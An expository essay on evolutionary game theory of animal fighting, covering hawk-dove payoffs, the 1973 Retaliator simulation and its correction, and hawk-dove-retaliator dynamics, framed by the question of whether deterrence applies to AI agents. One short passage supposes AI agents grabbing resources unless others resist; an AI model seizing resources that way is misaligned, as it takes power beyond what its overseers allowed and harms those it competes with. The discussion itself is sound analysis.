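# Retaliator and Punisher Strategies in Evolutionary Models of Aggression, and Whether Their Conditions Hold for AI Agents

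## Why animals hold back in fights, and the hawk-dove game

Retaliation and punishment are two ways an animal can leave others worse off for attacking it. Biologists study both with evolutionary game theory. They treat inherited ways of behaving as strategies, score each by the offspring it leads to, and work out which would last under natural selection. John Maynard Smith, a biologist at the University of Sussex, and George Price, of the Galton Laboratory in London, brought this approach to wide notice in 1973 with a short paper on fighting between animals of the same species. Its central idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy, soon spread well beyond the study of fighting. Sigmund recalls in *The Emergence of Evolutionary Stability* that Richard Dawkins gave the idea a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and had a hunch that it would come to rank among the most important advances in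 evolutionary theory since Darwin.

### The puzzle of limited fighting

When two males fight over a mate or a territory, the winner passes on more of his genes than the loser does. So one might expect evolution to have produced the deadliest possible weapons, and males who use them to the full. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, pointed to animals that do nothing of the kind. In many snake species the males wrestle and never use their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash and push antler against antler, furiously, yet they do not attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx has horns so long and so swept back that two males have to kneel, heads between their knees, before they can point them at each other. (These examples came from older natural history, the oryx from Darwin himself.)

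In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) thought the most common explanation for restraint in fights was probably that it is good for the species. Julian Huxley, for example, wrote in 1956 that dangerous weapons are rare because their use "would militate against the survival of the species".

Suppose every male in a population of snakes wrestles, except one that inherits a readiness to bite. He wins his fights and fathers more young, many of them biters, so biting spreads even if it harms the species in the long run. For restraint to persist because it benefits the species, groups of wrestlers would have to replace groups of biters faster than biters spread within each group. Biologists call this process group selection. Maynard Smith and Price did not rule it out, but they thought it works only in rather special circumstances and could not by itself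 explain the elaborate anatomy and behaviour of limited fighting in so many species. Restraint therefore had to benefit the individual animal that practises it.

Kinship was another possible explanation for restraint. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had stressed that an over-aggressive animal may injure its close relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Maynard Smith and Price left relatives out of their model because they wanted to know whether self-interest alone could make animals hold back.

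### Payoffs

Evolutionary game theorists compare the benefit of winning territory with the harm of injury by measuring both in reproductive success. A contest is an encounter in which two individuals want the same resource, and its payoff to an animal is the change it makes to the number of offspring that animal can expect. Maynard Smith thought that this put biologists in a better position than students of human conflict, who have no obvious way to weigh money against injury or death. In principle, biologists can weigh food against wounds by their effects on an animal's expected number of offspring, but either effect is hard to measure in a wild deer.

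V is the value of the contested resource, and C is the cost of a serious injury, in the same units. V measures how much better the winner does than a loser who leaves unhurt. Maynard Smith gives the example of two birds contesting a patch too small for both. The loser will nest elsewhere, probably in a worse place, and V is the difference between the broods that the two places would support. An uninjured loser therefore scores 0, and V is small when the next patch is nearly as good.

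A strategy here is an inherited rule about what to do in a contest, so animals don't need to calculate. In classical game theory people choose strategies by reasoning, but in this theory "natural selection replaces reason", as Maynard Smith (1989) later put it in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*.

The payoff of a rule depends on which rules the other animals follow. An animal that bites does well if its opponents only wrestle, but badly if they bite too. Biologists call this frequency dependence, and it means we can't identify the best strategy without knowing what the rest of the population does.

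### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price therefore looked for a strategy that holds its ground once it is common. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once most of the population follows it. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an individual playing I against an opponent playing J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

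- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A newcomer must either do worse than the common type against opponents of the common type, or do equally well against them and worse than the common type against other newcomers.

The reason for this form appears when one writes out the averages. Let a small share ε of the population play J while everyone else plays I, and let opponents meet at random. The average payoffs are

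- for I: (1 − ε) E(I, I) + ε E(I, J)
- for J: (1 − ε) E(J, I) + ε E(J, J)

While J is rare, nearly every opponent plays I, so the terms with (1 − ε) determine which strategy does better. The rare meetings with J make the difference only if those terms are equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows why the tie-break matters with a small example. Suppose that everyone plays a strategy S2 and earns 1 per encounter. A mutant playing S1 also earns 1 against S2, so selection does not act against it, but two S1 players who meet earn 2 each. S1 may become common enough for its players to meet through neutral drift (a chance change in the frequency of a type that does exactly as well as the common one), and from then on it takes over. The original population was open to invasion even though it was at a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory,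 in which no player can do better by switching alone. The same kind of tie matters a great deal for Retaliator.

An ESS is stable only against the alternatives that the modeller has listed, as *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) stressed, so adding a new strategy may change which strategies are stable. A game may also have several ESSs, or none. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, the mathematician John Haigh proved that a game with two pure strategies always has an ESS, trivial cases aside, while some games with three have none.

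### Hawks and Doves

The simplest model of fighting has two strategies. A Hawk always escalates, meaning it uses tactics that can injure, and it stops only when it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove (Mouse in the 1973 paper) never escalates, and it retreats if attacked. All the animals are equally strong, and neither contestant owns the resource beforehand.

When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain V or lose C, so each expects (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Dove leaves at once and gets 0, and the Hawk gets V. When two Doves meet, they display at each other until one gives way. Each has an even chance of winning V, so each expects V/2. The table gives the payoff to the animal named on the left, with the values for V = 2 and C = 4 after the equals sign.

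| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

A population of Doves is not stable, because the first Hawk to appear in it earns 2 per contest while the Doves earn 1. V is always larger than V/2, so Dove cannot be an ESS at any values of V and C. A population of Hawks is not stable here either, because Hawks lose 1 per contest on average and a rare Dove among them loses nothing. If the resource were worth more than the injury (V > C), two Hawks would gain on average from fighting each other, and Hawk would be the ESS.

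With V < C, each type does better when it is rare, so the population settles at a mixture. To find it, let p be the share of Hawks. The average payoffs are

- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

At the resting point these must be equal, since otherwise the better-paid type would still be spreading. Subtracting the Dove's payoff from the Hawk's leaves (V − pC)/2, which is zero when

p = V/C.

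With V = 2 and C = 4, half the population are Hawks. A Hawk then earns ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5 per contest, and a Dove earns ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

Equal payoffs show only that the population can rest at this point. To show that it is an ESS, Maynard Smith and Parker treated the mixture as a single strategy I, "play Hawk with probability V/C", and pitted it against a mutant J that plays Hawk with some other probability q. Both earn the same against I, so the tie-break applies. After some algebra,

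E(I, J) − E(J, J) = (C/2)(V/C − q)²,

which is positive for every q other than V/C. A mutant that plays Hawk too often runs into its own kind and gets hurt; one that plays Hawk too seldom leaves resources for others to take.

Kohli and Haslam (2017), in *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, track the population over time with an equation in which each type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For this game the share of Hawks, p, changes at the rate (C/2) p(1 − p)(V/C − p), so it rises when it is below V/C and falls when it is above. Any population that starts with some of both types ends at V/C. A share of one half, for example, could mean that half the animals are Hawks for life or that every animal plays Hawk in half of its contests.

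### Stable does not mean good for the group

In the stable population, Hawks and Doves both earn 0.5 per contest. Everyone would earn 1 if the population were made up only of Doves, so the presence of Hawks leaves everyone worse off, including the Hawks.

Injuries account for the whole loss. Half the animals are Hawks, so a quarter of contests are between two Hawks, and injury lowers the loser's payoff by 4 in each of those. This averages 1 per contest, or 0.5 per participant, which equals the gap.

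*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Group Versus Individual Selection* (2020), a teaching chapter, uses the same comparison to argue against the good-of-the-species explanation. If selection worked for the benefit of the group, the population should move towards all Doves. In the model it moves away, because a single Hawk among Doves does so well. The chapter concedes that this shows only that group selection does not operate in the model, which is to be expected because the model counts only individual offspring. The result does show that a benefit to the group cannot explain restraint without a mechanism that stops the first Hawk.

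The model favours Doves by assuming that two of them can settle a contest without losing time or energy. Some species have what Maynard Smith called tournaments, such as antler-pushing in deer, where the stronger animal wins and neither is badly hurt. In a pure display, without contact, the winner is whichever animal keeps going longer, which takes time and energy. He worked out that the stable behaviour in such contests is for animals to vary unpredictably in how long they persist, and that on average their losses of time and energy cancel out their gains. Two Doves would then earn 0 each instead of 1. With V = 2 and C = 4, the share of Hawks rises from a half to two thirds, and the average payoff drops to 0, the same as in a population of Doves. The best mixture for the group would be one third Hawks, with an average payoff of about 0.33. So the claim that Doves alone do best depends on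 displays taking little time and energy, but the stable population does worse than the best one either way.

The hawk-dove game partly solves the original puzzle. It explains why aggression does not take over where injuries are serious, and it predicts less aggression as they become more serious. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives an example with V = 2 and C = 10, where Hawks make up 20% of the population and two Hawks meet in only 4% of contests. But the proportion of Hawks, V/C, stays above zero as long as the resource is worth anything, so the model does not explain the snakes in the original puzzle, which do not bite at all.

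### Fighting back

Hawks persist because Doves are safe to attack. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith recalled that Price had argued in an unpublished paper, entirely in words, that the dangers of retaliation make ritualised fighting stable. In their joint paper, they turned this argument into a strategy called Retaliator, which never escalates first but escalates in the same contest if its opponent does, and tested it against four other strategies in a computer simulation.

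One of those others was Bully, which escalates against passive opponents and backs down from those that fight back. Later modellers added Bourgeois, which plays Hawk when it owns the resource and Dove when it is the intruder, so ownership settles the contest without a fight. A Punisher harms an offender after the offence, at some loss to itself, and gains, if at all, from the offender's later behaviour.

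Retaliation and punishment work differently, though everyday language treats them as the same. A Retaliator hits back while the resource is still at stake, so it may still win the contest. It needs no memory, and the strategies in the 1973 simulation kept no record of earlier contests. A Punisher acts after the offence is over. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) sets out the definition given by the biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker. One individual cheats and lowers its partner's payoff, the partner accepts a temporary loss to harm the cheat, and the cheat then cooperates more with the punisher, whose payoff rises. Under this definition, the punisher does not recover its loss if the two never meet again or if the offender does not change its behaviour.

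Some people make a similar argument about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps, often with tools and alongside other agents. They argue that grabbing resources would be unprofitable for these agents because others would resist. That depends on whether the conditions that make aggression unprofitable among animals also hold for AI agents.

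## The 1973 computer simulation and its correction

Price's idea that retaliation keeps fights harmless probably came from the study of war. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, connect it with Cold War theorists such as Thomas Schelling, who thought that the threat of retaliation could keep two hostile powers out of a ruinous conflict. Price knew this work well and had a contract for a Cold War book that he never finished.

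Price submitted his first manuscript on animal fights in 1968, and the joint paper appeared five years later. According to Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he struggled most to find strategies that would resist small perturbations in his computer simulations. Maynard Smith solved the computer problems and wrote the paper. But Retaliator, the strategy it recommended, turned out to be vulnerable to small perturbations.

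### The design

In each simulated contest, two animals take turns making moves. At each move, an animal can use conventional tactics, such as wrestling in snakes, or dangerous tactics, such as biting. It can also retreat, in which case the contest ends and its opponent wins. Each dangerous blow has a 0.10 chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreats.

All the animals fight equally well, and they respond only to what has happened so far in the current contest. Maynard Smith and Price gave them five strategies:

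- Mouse (the Dove of the hawk-dove game) uses only conventional tactics. It retreats at the first dangerous blow, before the blow can injure it.
- Hawk uses dangerous tactics at every move until it suffers a serious injury or its opponent leaves.
- Bully opens with a dangerous blow and keeps striking an opponent that responds conventionally. If the opponent strikes, Bully switches to conventional tactics, and it retreats at the second blow.
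- Retaliator uses conventional tactics but answers every dangerous blow with one of its own.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, except that at any peaceful point it has a 0.05 chance of striking first. If the opponent hits back, it returns to conventional tactics. If not, it keeps striking.

Mouse, Retaliator and Prober-Retaliator also give up once a contest has lasted a set number of moves, so peaceful contests do end.

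The paper shows one contest between two Prober-Retaliators. Each made eleven harmless moves, and then the first animal struck. The other struck back, and both returned to conventional tactics. Eight moves later the first animal struck again and its opponent retreated. An uninjured Prober-Retaliator always hits back in this simulation, so that last strike must have caused a serious injury.

The winner of a contest gains 60, and a seriously injured animal loses 100. An animal loses 2 for each blow that doesn't seriously injure it (a "scratch"). Every animal that escapes serious injury also gains between 0 (in the longest contests) and 20 (in very short ones) for the time and energy it saved. Retreating unhurt carries no penalty in itself, because the authors had in mind a species whose males get more than one chance to mate. In the notation of the hawk-dove game, V is 60 and C is 100.

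The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings of the five strategies, including each strategy against itself. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left against the opponent at the top.

| | Hawk | Mouse | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
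| Bully | 4.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

### Reading the table

A strategy's column shows whether it is stable. The Hawk column, for example, shows the average payoffs in a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, where any newcomer will nearly always meet a Hawk. Hawks there earn −19.5 on average. When two Hawks fight, one wins 60 and the other loses 100, which averages −20, and the losses from scratches and the gains from time saved nearly cancel out. A Mouse there earns 19.5 and a Bully 4.9, so both would spread, and Hawk is not an ESS.

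Mouse fails because Hawks and Bullies earn 80.0 against Mice, while Mice earn 29.0 against each other. Bully also fails because Bullies earn 41.5 against each other, and Hawks, Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators all earn more against them.

In the Retaliator column, no strategy earns more than Retaliator's own 29.0. Prober-Retaliator comes close with 26.9, while Bully earns 11.9 and Hawk −18.1. On this basis, Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS and Prober-Retaliator almost one. They expected a population to eventually consist mainly of these two types, with mutation keeping the others at a low frequency.

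Retaliators earn −22.3 against Hawks, the worst score in the Hawk column, because they stay and fight where a Mouse would leave. Retaliators do well when they are common because they mostly meet each other and wrestle, while a Hawk among them gets into one dangerous fight after another.

### The tie with Mouse

Mouse also earns 29.0 against Retaliator, the same as Retaliator earns against itself. Maynard Smith and Price mentioned this but did not think it mattered. Near the start of their paper, they loosely defined an ESS as a strategy against which no mutant does better, and Retaliator meets that definition. In a later section on contests without injury, they gave the exact definition, which includes a tie-break. Retaliator is not an ESS by that definition, because it earns 29.0 against Mouse, no more than Mouse earns against itself.

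Mice and Retaliators tie because they behave the same way when nobody strikes first. Natural selection therefore favors neither, and the share of Mice can rise or fall by neutral drift.

Other strategies can exploit Mice, so they can invade if drift makes Mice common enough. Let m be the share of Mice in a population of Mice and Retaliators. Both types earn 29.0 whatever the value of m, so a rare newcomer can spread if it earns more than 29.0. The values of m at which this happens follow from the 1973 table by simple arithmetic.

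| Newcomer | Average payoff | Profits when Mice exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Prober-Retaliator | 26.9 + 29.8m | about 7% |
| Bully | 11.9 + 68.1m | about 25% |
| Hawk | −18.1 + 98.1m | about 48% |

Maynard Smith and Price calculated the 7% figure themselves. They also pointed out that any real population includes young, old, ill or injured animals that will act like Mice whatever genes they carry. A real population may therefore pass the lowest threshold without any drift.

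Prober-Retaliators tend to reduce the number of Mice, whose presence lets them spread, so they do not necessarily lead to more violence. Against a Prober-Retaliator, a Mouse earns 17.2 and a Retaliator earns 23.1, so Mice decline as Prober-Retaliators become more common. Prober-Retaliators earn only 21.9 against each other, so Retaliators can then invade, which means Prober-Retaliator is not "almost" stable in any useful sense. The population can return to nearly all Retaliators, after which Mice may start to drift in again. Bullies can gain a foothold only if Mice exceed 25% of the population before Prober-Retaliators reduce their share.

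Even a few mutants of the other types break the tie. In the table, a Retaliator earns 5.9 more than a Mouse against a Prober-Retaliator and 37.6 more against a Bully, but 41.8 less against a Hawk. If the three kinds of mutant were equally common, these differences would nearly cancel out, leaving Retaliators with a slight advantage. With more Hawks among the mutants, selection would favour Mice.

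### Hawks and Bullies

J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves found the mistake and published a dynamic simulation in *Nature* in 1975. They followed a model population through many generations instead of checking one column at a time, and concluded that the stable outcome was a mixture of Hawks and Bullies.

Richard Dawkins had repeated the claim about Retaliator in *The Selfish Gene* in 1976, but he retracted it in the endnotes to the 1989 edition. He explained that Doves (his name for Mice) can drift into a population of Retaliators. He also called it rather silly to have said that Prober-Retaliator is nearly an ESS. Citing Gale and Eaves, he wrote that the true ESS is a stable mixture of Hawks and Bullies.

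The 1973 table is enough to check this. If a share h of the population are Hawks and the rest are Bullies, the average payoffs are

- Hawk: −19.5h + 74.6(1 − h)
- Bully: 4.9h + 41.5(1 − h)

They are equal when h is about 0.58, so the mixture is about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, and both earn about 20.4. Whichever of the two becomes more common than this does worse than the other, which keeps them in balance. A rare Mouse in this population would earn 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4. None of these three can invade, so Dawkins's correction holds for the published figures.

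Mouse falls short by less than one point and Retaliator by nine. A slightly larger reward for saving time would let some Mice into the mixture, so its exact make-up is not very reliable.

This population is much more dangerous than one of Retaliators. A third of all contests are between two Hawks, and each of these ends in a serious injury. Everyone earns 20.4 on average, compared with 29.0 in a population of Retaliators.

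Retaliators do badly here partly because they fight Hawks and partly because they are less effective than Hawks against Bullies. A Hawk strikes at every move and quickly drives a Bully away, which earns it 74.6. A Retaliator stops striking as soon as the Bully turns peaceful, and the Bully responds by striking again. The Retaliator usually wins, but it spends more time and takes more blows, and earns 57.1.

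This detail helps explain why later mathematical studies of the game reached different results. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, used simplified payoffs in which a Retaliator earns exactly as much as a Hawk against Hawks and against Bullies. As long as the resource was worth more than the time spent contesting it, their population moved towards Retaliator and did not settle at a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. Retaliator still tied with Mouse, and they described how Mice could drift in until other strategies could spread, after which a cycle leading back to Retaliator might begin.

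In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, Zeeman summarised an analysis of a version with four strategies, without Prober-Retaliator. He found that Retaliator was the best strategy but only a weak attractor, meaning that a disturbed population would not reliably return to it. This was because the game itself was unstable, so tiny changes in the payoffs could change the course of evolution. When he adjusted the game to remove this instability, Retaliator became a proper attractor, but to his surprise a second attractor also appeared, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies.

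The final mix of strategies in a population may then depend on the initial mix. A small number of Retaliators among Hawks and Bullies earn less than the average. If Retaliators made up more than about a fifth of the population, with Hawks and Bullies in their usual proportions, they would earn more than the average under the 1973 payoffs and begin to spread.

The correction refutes the claim that Retaliator is an ESS, but it does not show that every population of Retaliators will turn into one of Hawks and Bullies. Drift would first have to make Mice common enough, and probers would have to fail to reverse it. How often that happens depends on the size of the population and on which mutants appear, neither of which is in the table. It also depends on Retaliators and Mice earning exactly the same payoff, because selection would work against the drift if Retaliators earned even slightly more.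 That possibility is easier to study in the game with only Hawks, Doves and Retaliators.

In his 1974 paper, Maynard Smith still wrote that the 1973 model seemed adequate to explain why more dangerous weapons do not evolve in species that settle contests by trials of strength. Two years later, he and Parker concluded that contests between animals with no difference in strength or ownership are likely to have a mixed ESS, as the hawk-dove game does, rather than a single strategy that every animal follows.

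### When the model favours Hawks

Maynard Smith and Price expected their result to hold under moderate changes in the numbers. They named two large changes that would make Hawk the stable strategy.

The first was to raise the chance that a dangerous blow causes serious injury from 0.10 to 0.90. A Retaliator never strikes first, so a Hawk always gets the opening blow against it. At 0.10 this advantage is small, and the Hawk wins about 53% of the time. At 0.90 it wins about 91% of the time, since most Retaliators never get the chance to hit back. A Hawk among Retaliators would then earn roughly twice what the Retaliators earn from each other. The authors thought that species with weapons this dangerous were probably rare, because kin selection would work against such weapons.

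A devastating first strike is enough to defeat retaliation, but their claim that Hawk would then be an ESS also requires that the first blow usually injure Mice. Under the rules they printed, a Mouse always escapes before a blow can injure it, so it would earn about 19.5 in a population of Hawks. The Hawks would earn about −10 from each other, and Mice would spread.

The other change gave an unhurt loser −100, the same payoff as serious injury. This would describe a species in which a male fights only once in his life and all his reproductive success depends on the result. Half the Retaliators in peaceful contests would now lose 100 by giving up, which lowers the average payoff from 29.0 to about −21. A Hawk among them would do better, still earning −18.1, because Hawks never retreat unhurt. In the opposite case, where the payoff is −500 for serious injury and still 0 for retreat, the authors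 expected selection to favour caution even more strongly. They had in mind long-lived animals with many chances to mate.

Leimar and McNamara think later research has made this point about the future more important than retaliation itself. In their view, dangerous fighting evolves when the current prize is large compared with the reproduction an animal can still expect, and threats of retaliation are not the deciding factor. Maynard Smith and Price had mentioned both factors, attributing restraint to the harm that retaliation does to Hawks and to the mating opportunities still open to an animal that retreats unhurt.

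Maynard Smith and Price also recognised that real fights are far more complicated than their simulation. An animal that is good at pushing or wrestling is probably also good at dangerous fighting, so each side learns about the other during the harmless stage of a contest. An animal can then strike first mainly at weaker opponents and retreat early from much stronger ones, which combines Prober-Retaliator with Mouse. Many species also have more than two levels of fighting. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that cats, which have dangerous teeth and claws, avoid killing each other by escalating through many small steps before the most dangerous level.

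They drew another idea from the Hawk column, where Mouse has the highest payoff. If the best response to a Hawk is to leave at once, animals gain from recognising reckless opponents and avoiding them. Animals can then gain by looking reckless, and some threat displays do resemble uncontrollable rage. But if most of the rage is fake, opponents do better by standing their ground. Only a sign of recklessness that cannot be faked would keep its value. A possible example they gave was musth in male elephants, a periodic state of aggression in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

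If animals treated any physical attack as dangerous, the model would lead to contests fought by threats from a distance. Maynard Smith and Price thought this might apply to cattle, which have dangerous horns and charge clumsily. But some animals would still have to back their threats with force. Otherwise a mutant that ignored threats would suffer no penalty, and its descendants would spread.

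## The mathematics of the hawk-dove-retaliator game

The tie that invalidated the 1973 result can be studied by hand in a game with only Hawks, Doves and Retaliators. A Retaliator treats Doves and other Retaliators as a Dove would, and Hawks as a Hawk would, so its payoffs are those of the hawk-dove game. The model gives the Hawk no benefit from striking first, so a Hawk and a Retaliator that meet each expect (V − C)/2. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the animal named on the left are as follows.

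| | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither Hawk nor Dove is an ESS, for the same reasons as in the hawk-dove game.

Retaliator does better, because a Hawk among Retaliators earns −1 while the Retaliators earn 1 from each other. The textbook chapter *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* simulates a population that starts with 95% Retaliators and 5% Hawks, and the Hawks disappear. Hawks would disappear from any starting mixture of the two, because a Retaliator earns as much as a Hawk against Hawks and more against Retaliators.

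A Dove among Retaliators earns 1, the same as they do, and the tie-break does not separate the two strategies, so Retaliator is not an ESS here either. The chapter calls it neutrally stable, which means no rare type does better but at least one does equally well.

A figure caption in the same chapter calls Retaliator an ESS, which contradicts the chapter's own test. In *Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games*, Ahmed, Hegazi and Elgazzar also call it the ESS of this game.

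### How many Retaliators keep Hawks out

Let r be the share of Retaliators in a population where everyone else is a Dove. Nobody fights, and everyone earns V/2. A rare Hawk gets V from each Dove and (V − C)/2 from each Retaliator, so on average it earns

(1 − r)V + r(V − C)/2.

Subtracting V/2 leaves V/2 − r(V + C)/2. Hawks lose out when this is negative, which happens when

r > V/(V + C).

With V = 2 and C = 4, a Hawk earns 2 − 3r and the others earn 1, so Retaliators keep Hawks out as long as they make up more than a third of the population. A higher cost of injury lowers this threshold, which falls to one sixth when C = 10.

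Hawks therefore cannot invade as long as Doves make up no more than two thirds of the population. These Doves benefit from the Retaliators' protection but do not contribute to it. While there are no Hawks, this does not reduce the Retaliators' payoff, so selection does not limit the number of Doves.

The deterrent can weaken unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose neutral drift reduces Retaliators from 90% of the population to 35%. Every contest is still peaceful and everyone still earns 1. If drift reduced them further, to 30%, a Hawk would earn 1.1, but this makes no difference until a Hawk appears.

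Because drift is equally likely to go either way, the average future share of Retaliators equals their present share. If no new mutations occur, a population that starts with 90% Retaliators therefore has a 15% chance of falling to one third Retaliators before its last Dove disappears, and one that starts with 50% has a 75% chance.

### Two stable outcomes

Once Hawks have spread, Retaliators cannot easily remove them. In the stable mixture of half Hawks and half Doves, both types earn 0.5. A rare Retaliator meets Hawks half the time, earning −1, and Doves half the time, earning 1, for an average of 0. It does worse than a Dove because it stays to fight Hawks, and worse than a Hawk because it does not take the whole prize from Doves. Whenever V < C, a rare Retaliator in the stable mixture of Hawks and Doves earns exactly 0, while Hawks and Doves earn more.

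So the mixture of Hawks and Doves is an ESS in the larger game too, and the outcome depends on where the population starts. Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues (2018) draw the population's possible paths on a triangle in *Evolutionary games under incompetence*. Each corner represents a population of one type, each side a mixture of two, and the inside a mixture of all three.

Populations move away from the Hawk corner. The midpoint of the side between Hawk and Dove attracts any population that comes close to it. Every point on the side between Dove and Retaliator is a resting point, because the two types tie in all proportions. If Retaliators exceed one third there, a few added Hawks die out and the population returns to a point on that side. If there are fewer Retaliators, the Hawks spread and the population ends at the mixture of Hawks and Doves.

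The average payoffs show what happens inside the triangle. If h, d and r are the shares of Hawks, Doves and Retaliators, then

- Hawk: 3d − 1
- Dove: 1 − h
- Retaliator: 1 − 2h

A Dove earns h more than a Retaliator, so whenever there are any Hawks, Doves increase relative to Retaliators, even while both increase relative to Hawks.

The border between the two outcomes follows from these payoffs and the same growth equation as in the hawk-dove game. Let u be the number of Retaliators per Dove. Hawks die out if u is more than ½ and the number of Hawks per Dove is below

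1 + 2u ln u − 0.61u,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal numbers of Doves and Retaliators, the population can rid itself of Hawks if they start at less than about 16%. With three Retaliators per Dove, it can do so even if Hawks start at 58%. But a population with a third of each type ends up half Hawks and half Doves, with no Retaliators left. The threshold of one third therefore applies only when Hawks are very rare, and a larger group of Hawks can succeed against more Retaliators than that.

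### Breaking the tie

Dove and Retaliator are unlikely to tie exactly in real animals. Zeeman called a game stable if small enough changes in its payoffs leave the overall pattern of evolution unchanged. He proved that a stable game has at most one resting point between the corners on each side of the triangle. The hawk-dove-retaliator game is not stable, because it has a line of resting points between Dove and Retaliator. Almost any small change to the payoffs will replace that line with movement towards one of the two strategies. Zeeman recommended using stable models wherever small payoff changes are meaningful. His theorem does not determine which way the tie will break, which depends on factors the simple game leaves out.

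In *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), Maynard Smith broke the tie between Retaliator and Dove by letting a Retaliator do slightly better than a Dove when the two meet. If the Retaliator gets 1.1 and the Dove gets 0.9, a Dove or a Hawk among Retaliators earns less than they do, so Retaliator is a true ESS. Without Hawks, Retaliators earn 0.1 more than Doves in every mixture of the two, so their share rises from any starting point. Retaliators still earn more than Doves as long as Hawks make up less than about 9% of the population.

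The half-Hawk, half-Dove mixture is still stable after this change. A rare Retaliator in that mixture earns 0.05, while Hawks and Doves still earn 0.5. So the change makes Retaliator stable once it is common, but does not help it spread when it is rare. Zeeman's game with Bullies also had a second stable outcome.

Retaliators also need some way to gain this advantage over Doves. A Retaliator might sometimes test its opponent and discover that a Dove will not fight. But testing another Retaliator lowers its payoff, as it did for Prober-Retaliators in the 1973 simulation. Being ready to fight may also lower its payoff, for example if it has to grow and carry heavier weapons. If this readiness reduces a Retaliator's payoff even slightly in every contest, and it gains nothing extra from Doves, selection will favour Doves. Retaliators will then decline steadily until Hawks can invade.

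Occasional Hawks make the problem worse in this game by making retaliation less useful. Retaliators, unlike Doves, get hurt in fights with Hawks, but both benefit equally when the Hawks disappear.

Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of Doves and Retaliators, and groups of Hawks occasionally arrive, each making up 5% of the population. Selection removes the first group, but Retaliators fall from 50% to 47% in the process. They fall to 44% after the second group and 39% after the third. The fourth group shrinks to just under 3% and then starts to grow, because Doves are now too common. The population ends up half Hawks and half Doves. These figures follow from the payoffs above, with no drift or mutation.

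Bullies do make retaliation useful, as they did in the simulation by Maynard Smith and Price. Suppose for simplicity that a Bully takes the whole prize from a Dove but leaves at once when a Retaliator fights back. With V = 2 and C = 4, each meeting with a Bully then gives a Retaliator 2 more than it would give a Dove, and each meeting with a Hawk, which fights on, gives it 1 less. Selection favours Retaliators over Doves as long as Bullies are more than half as common as Hawks. But Bullies die out among Retaliators, so Retaliators keep this advantage only if new Bullies keep appearing through mutation or migration.

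### When animals make mistakes

So far, every animal has carried out its strategy perfectly. Kleshnina and colleagues modelled animals that choose one strategy but sometimes act out another, as they might in an unfamiliar environment. An animal's competence at carrying out its chosen strategy ranged from 0 to 1. At 0, its behaviour depended on that strategy as follows.

| Chosen strategy | acts as Hawk | acts as Dove | acts as Retaliator |
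|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Dove | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Retaliator | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The errors shrink in proportion as competence rises, and there are none when competence is 1. The table is an invented example and uses no animal data.

When competence is above one third but below 1, the only ESS is a mixture of Hawks and Doves. Retaliators can still drive out Hawks, but Doves then replace the Retaliators through selection, whereas in the game without errors they could do so only through drift. Once Doves have replaced the Retaliators, Hawks can return.

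The advantage to Doves is small. At a competence of 0.9, a Dove in a population of Retaliators earns about 0.913 and the Retaliators earn about 0.906. The difference arises because, when an opponent acts as a Hawk by mistake, a Retaliator fights and loses 1 on average, while a Dove leaves and loses nothing.

In this example, Doves also start fights by mistake a third more often than Retaliators do, which lowers their payoff. A short calculation with the same payoffs shows that, when errors are rare, Doves can invade a population of Retaliators only if they make this mistake less than one and a half times as often as Retaliators. Doves have the advantage if both types make it equally often, but the example is close enough to the limit that a different pattern of errors could favour Retaliators.

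Below a competence of one third, Hawk becomes the ESS. Kleshnina and colleagues conclude that natural selection favours aggression when competence is low and less harmful strategies as animals adapt. But "Hawk" here is the strategy an animal chooses, which may differ from how it acts. At a competence of 0, animals that choose Hawk act as Doves half the time, so a population of them behaves like the usual mixture of half Hawks and half Doves. At one third, they act as Hawks two thirds of the time. Choosing Hawk is advantageous because so many opponents that also chose Hawk back down by mistake. These populations fight more than Retaliators do, but much less than Hawks that never make mistakes.

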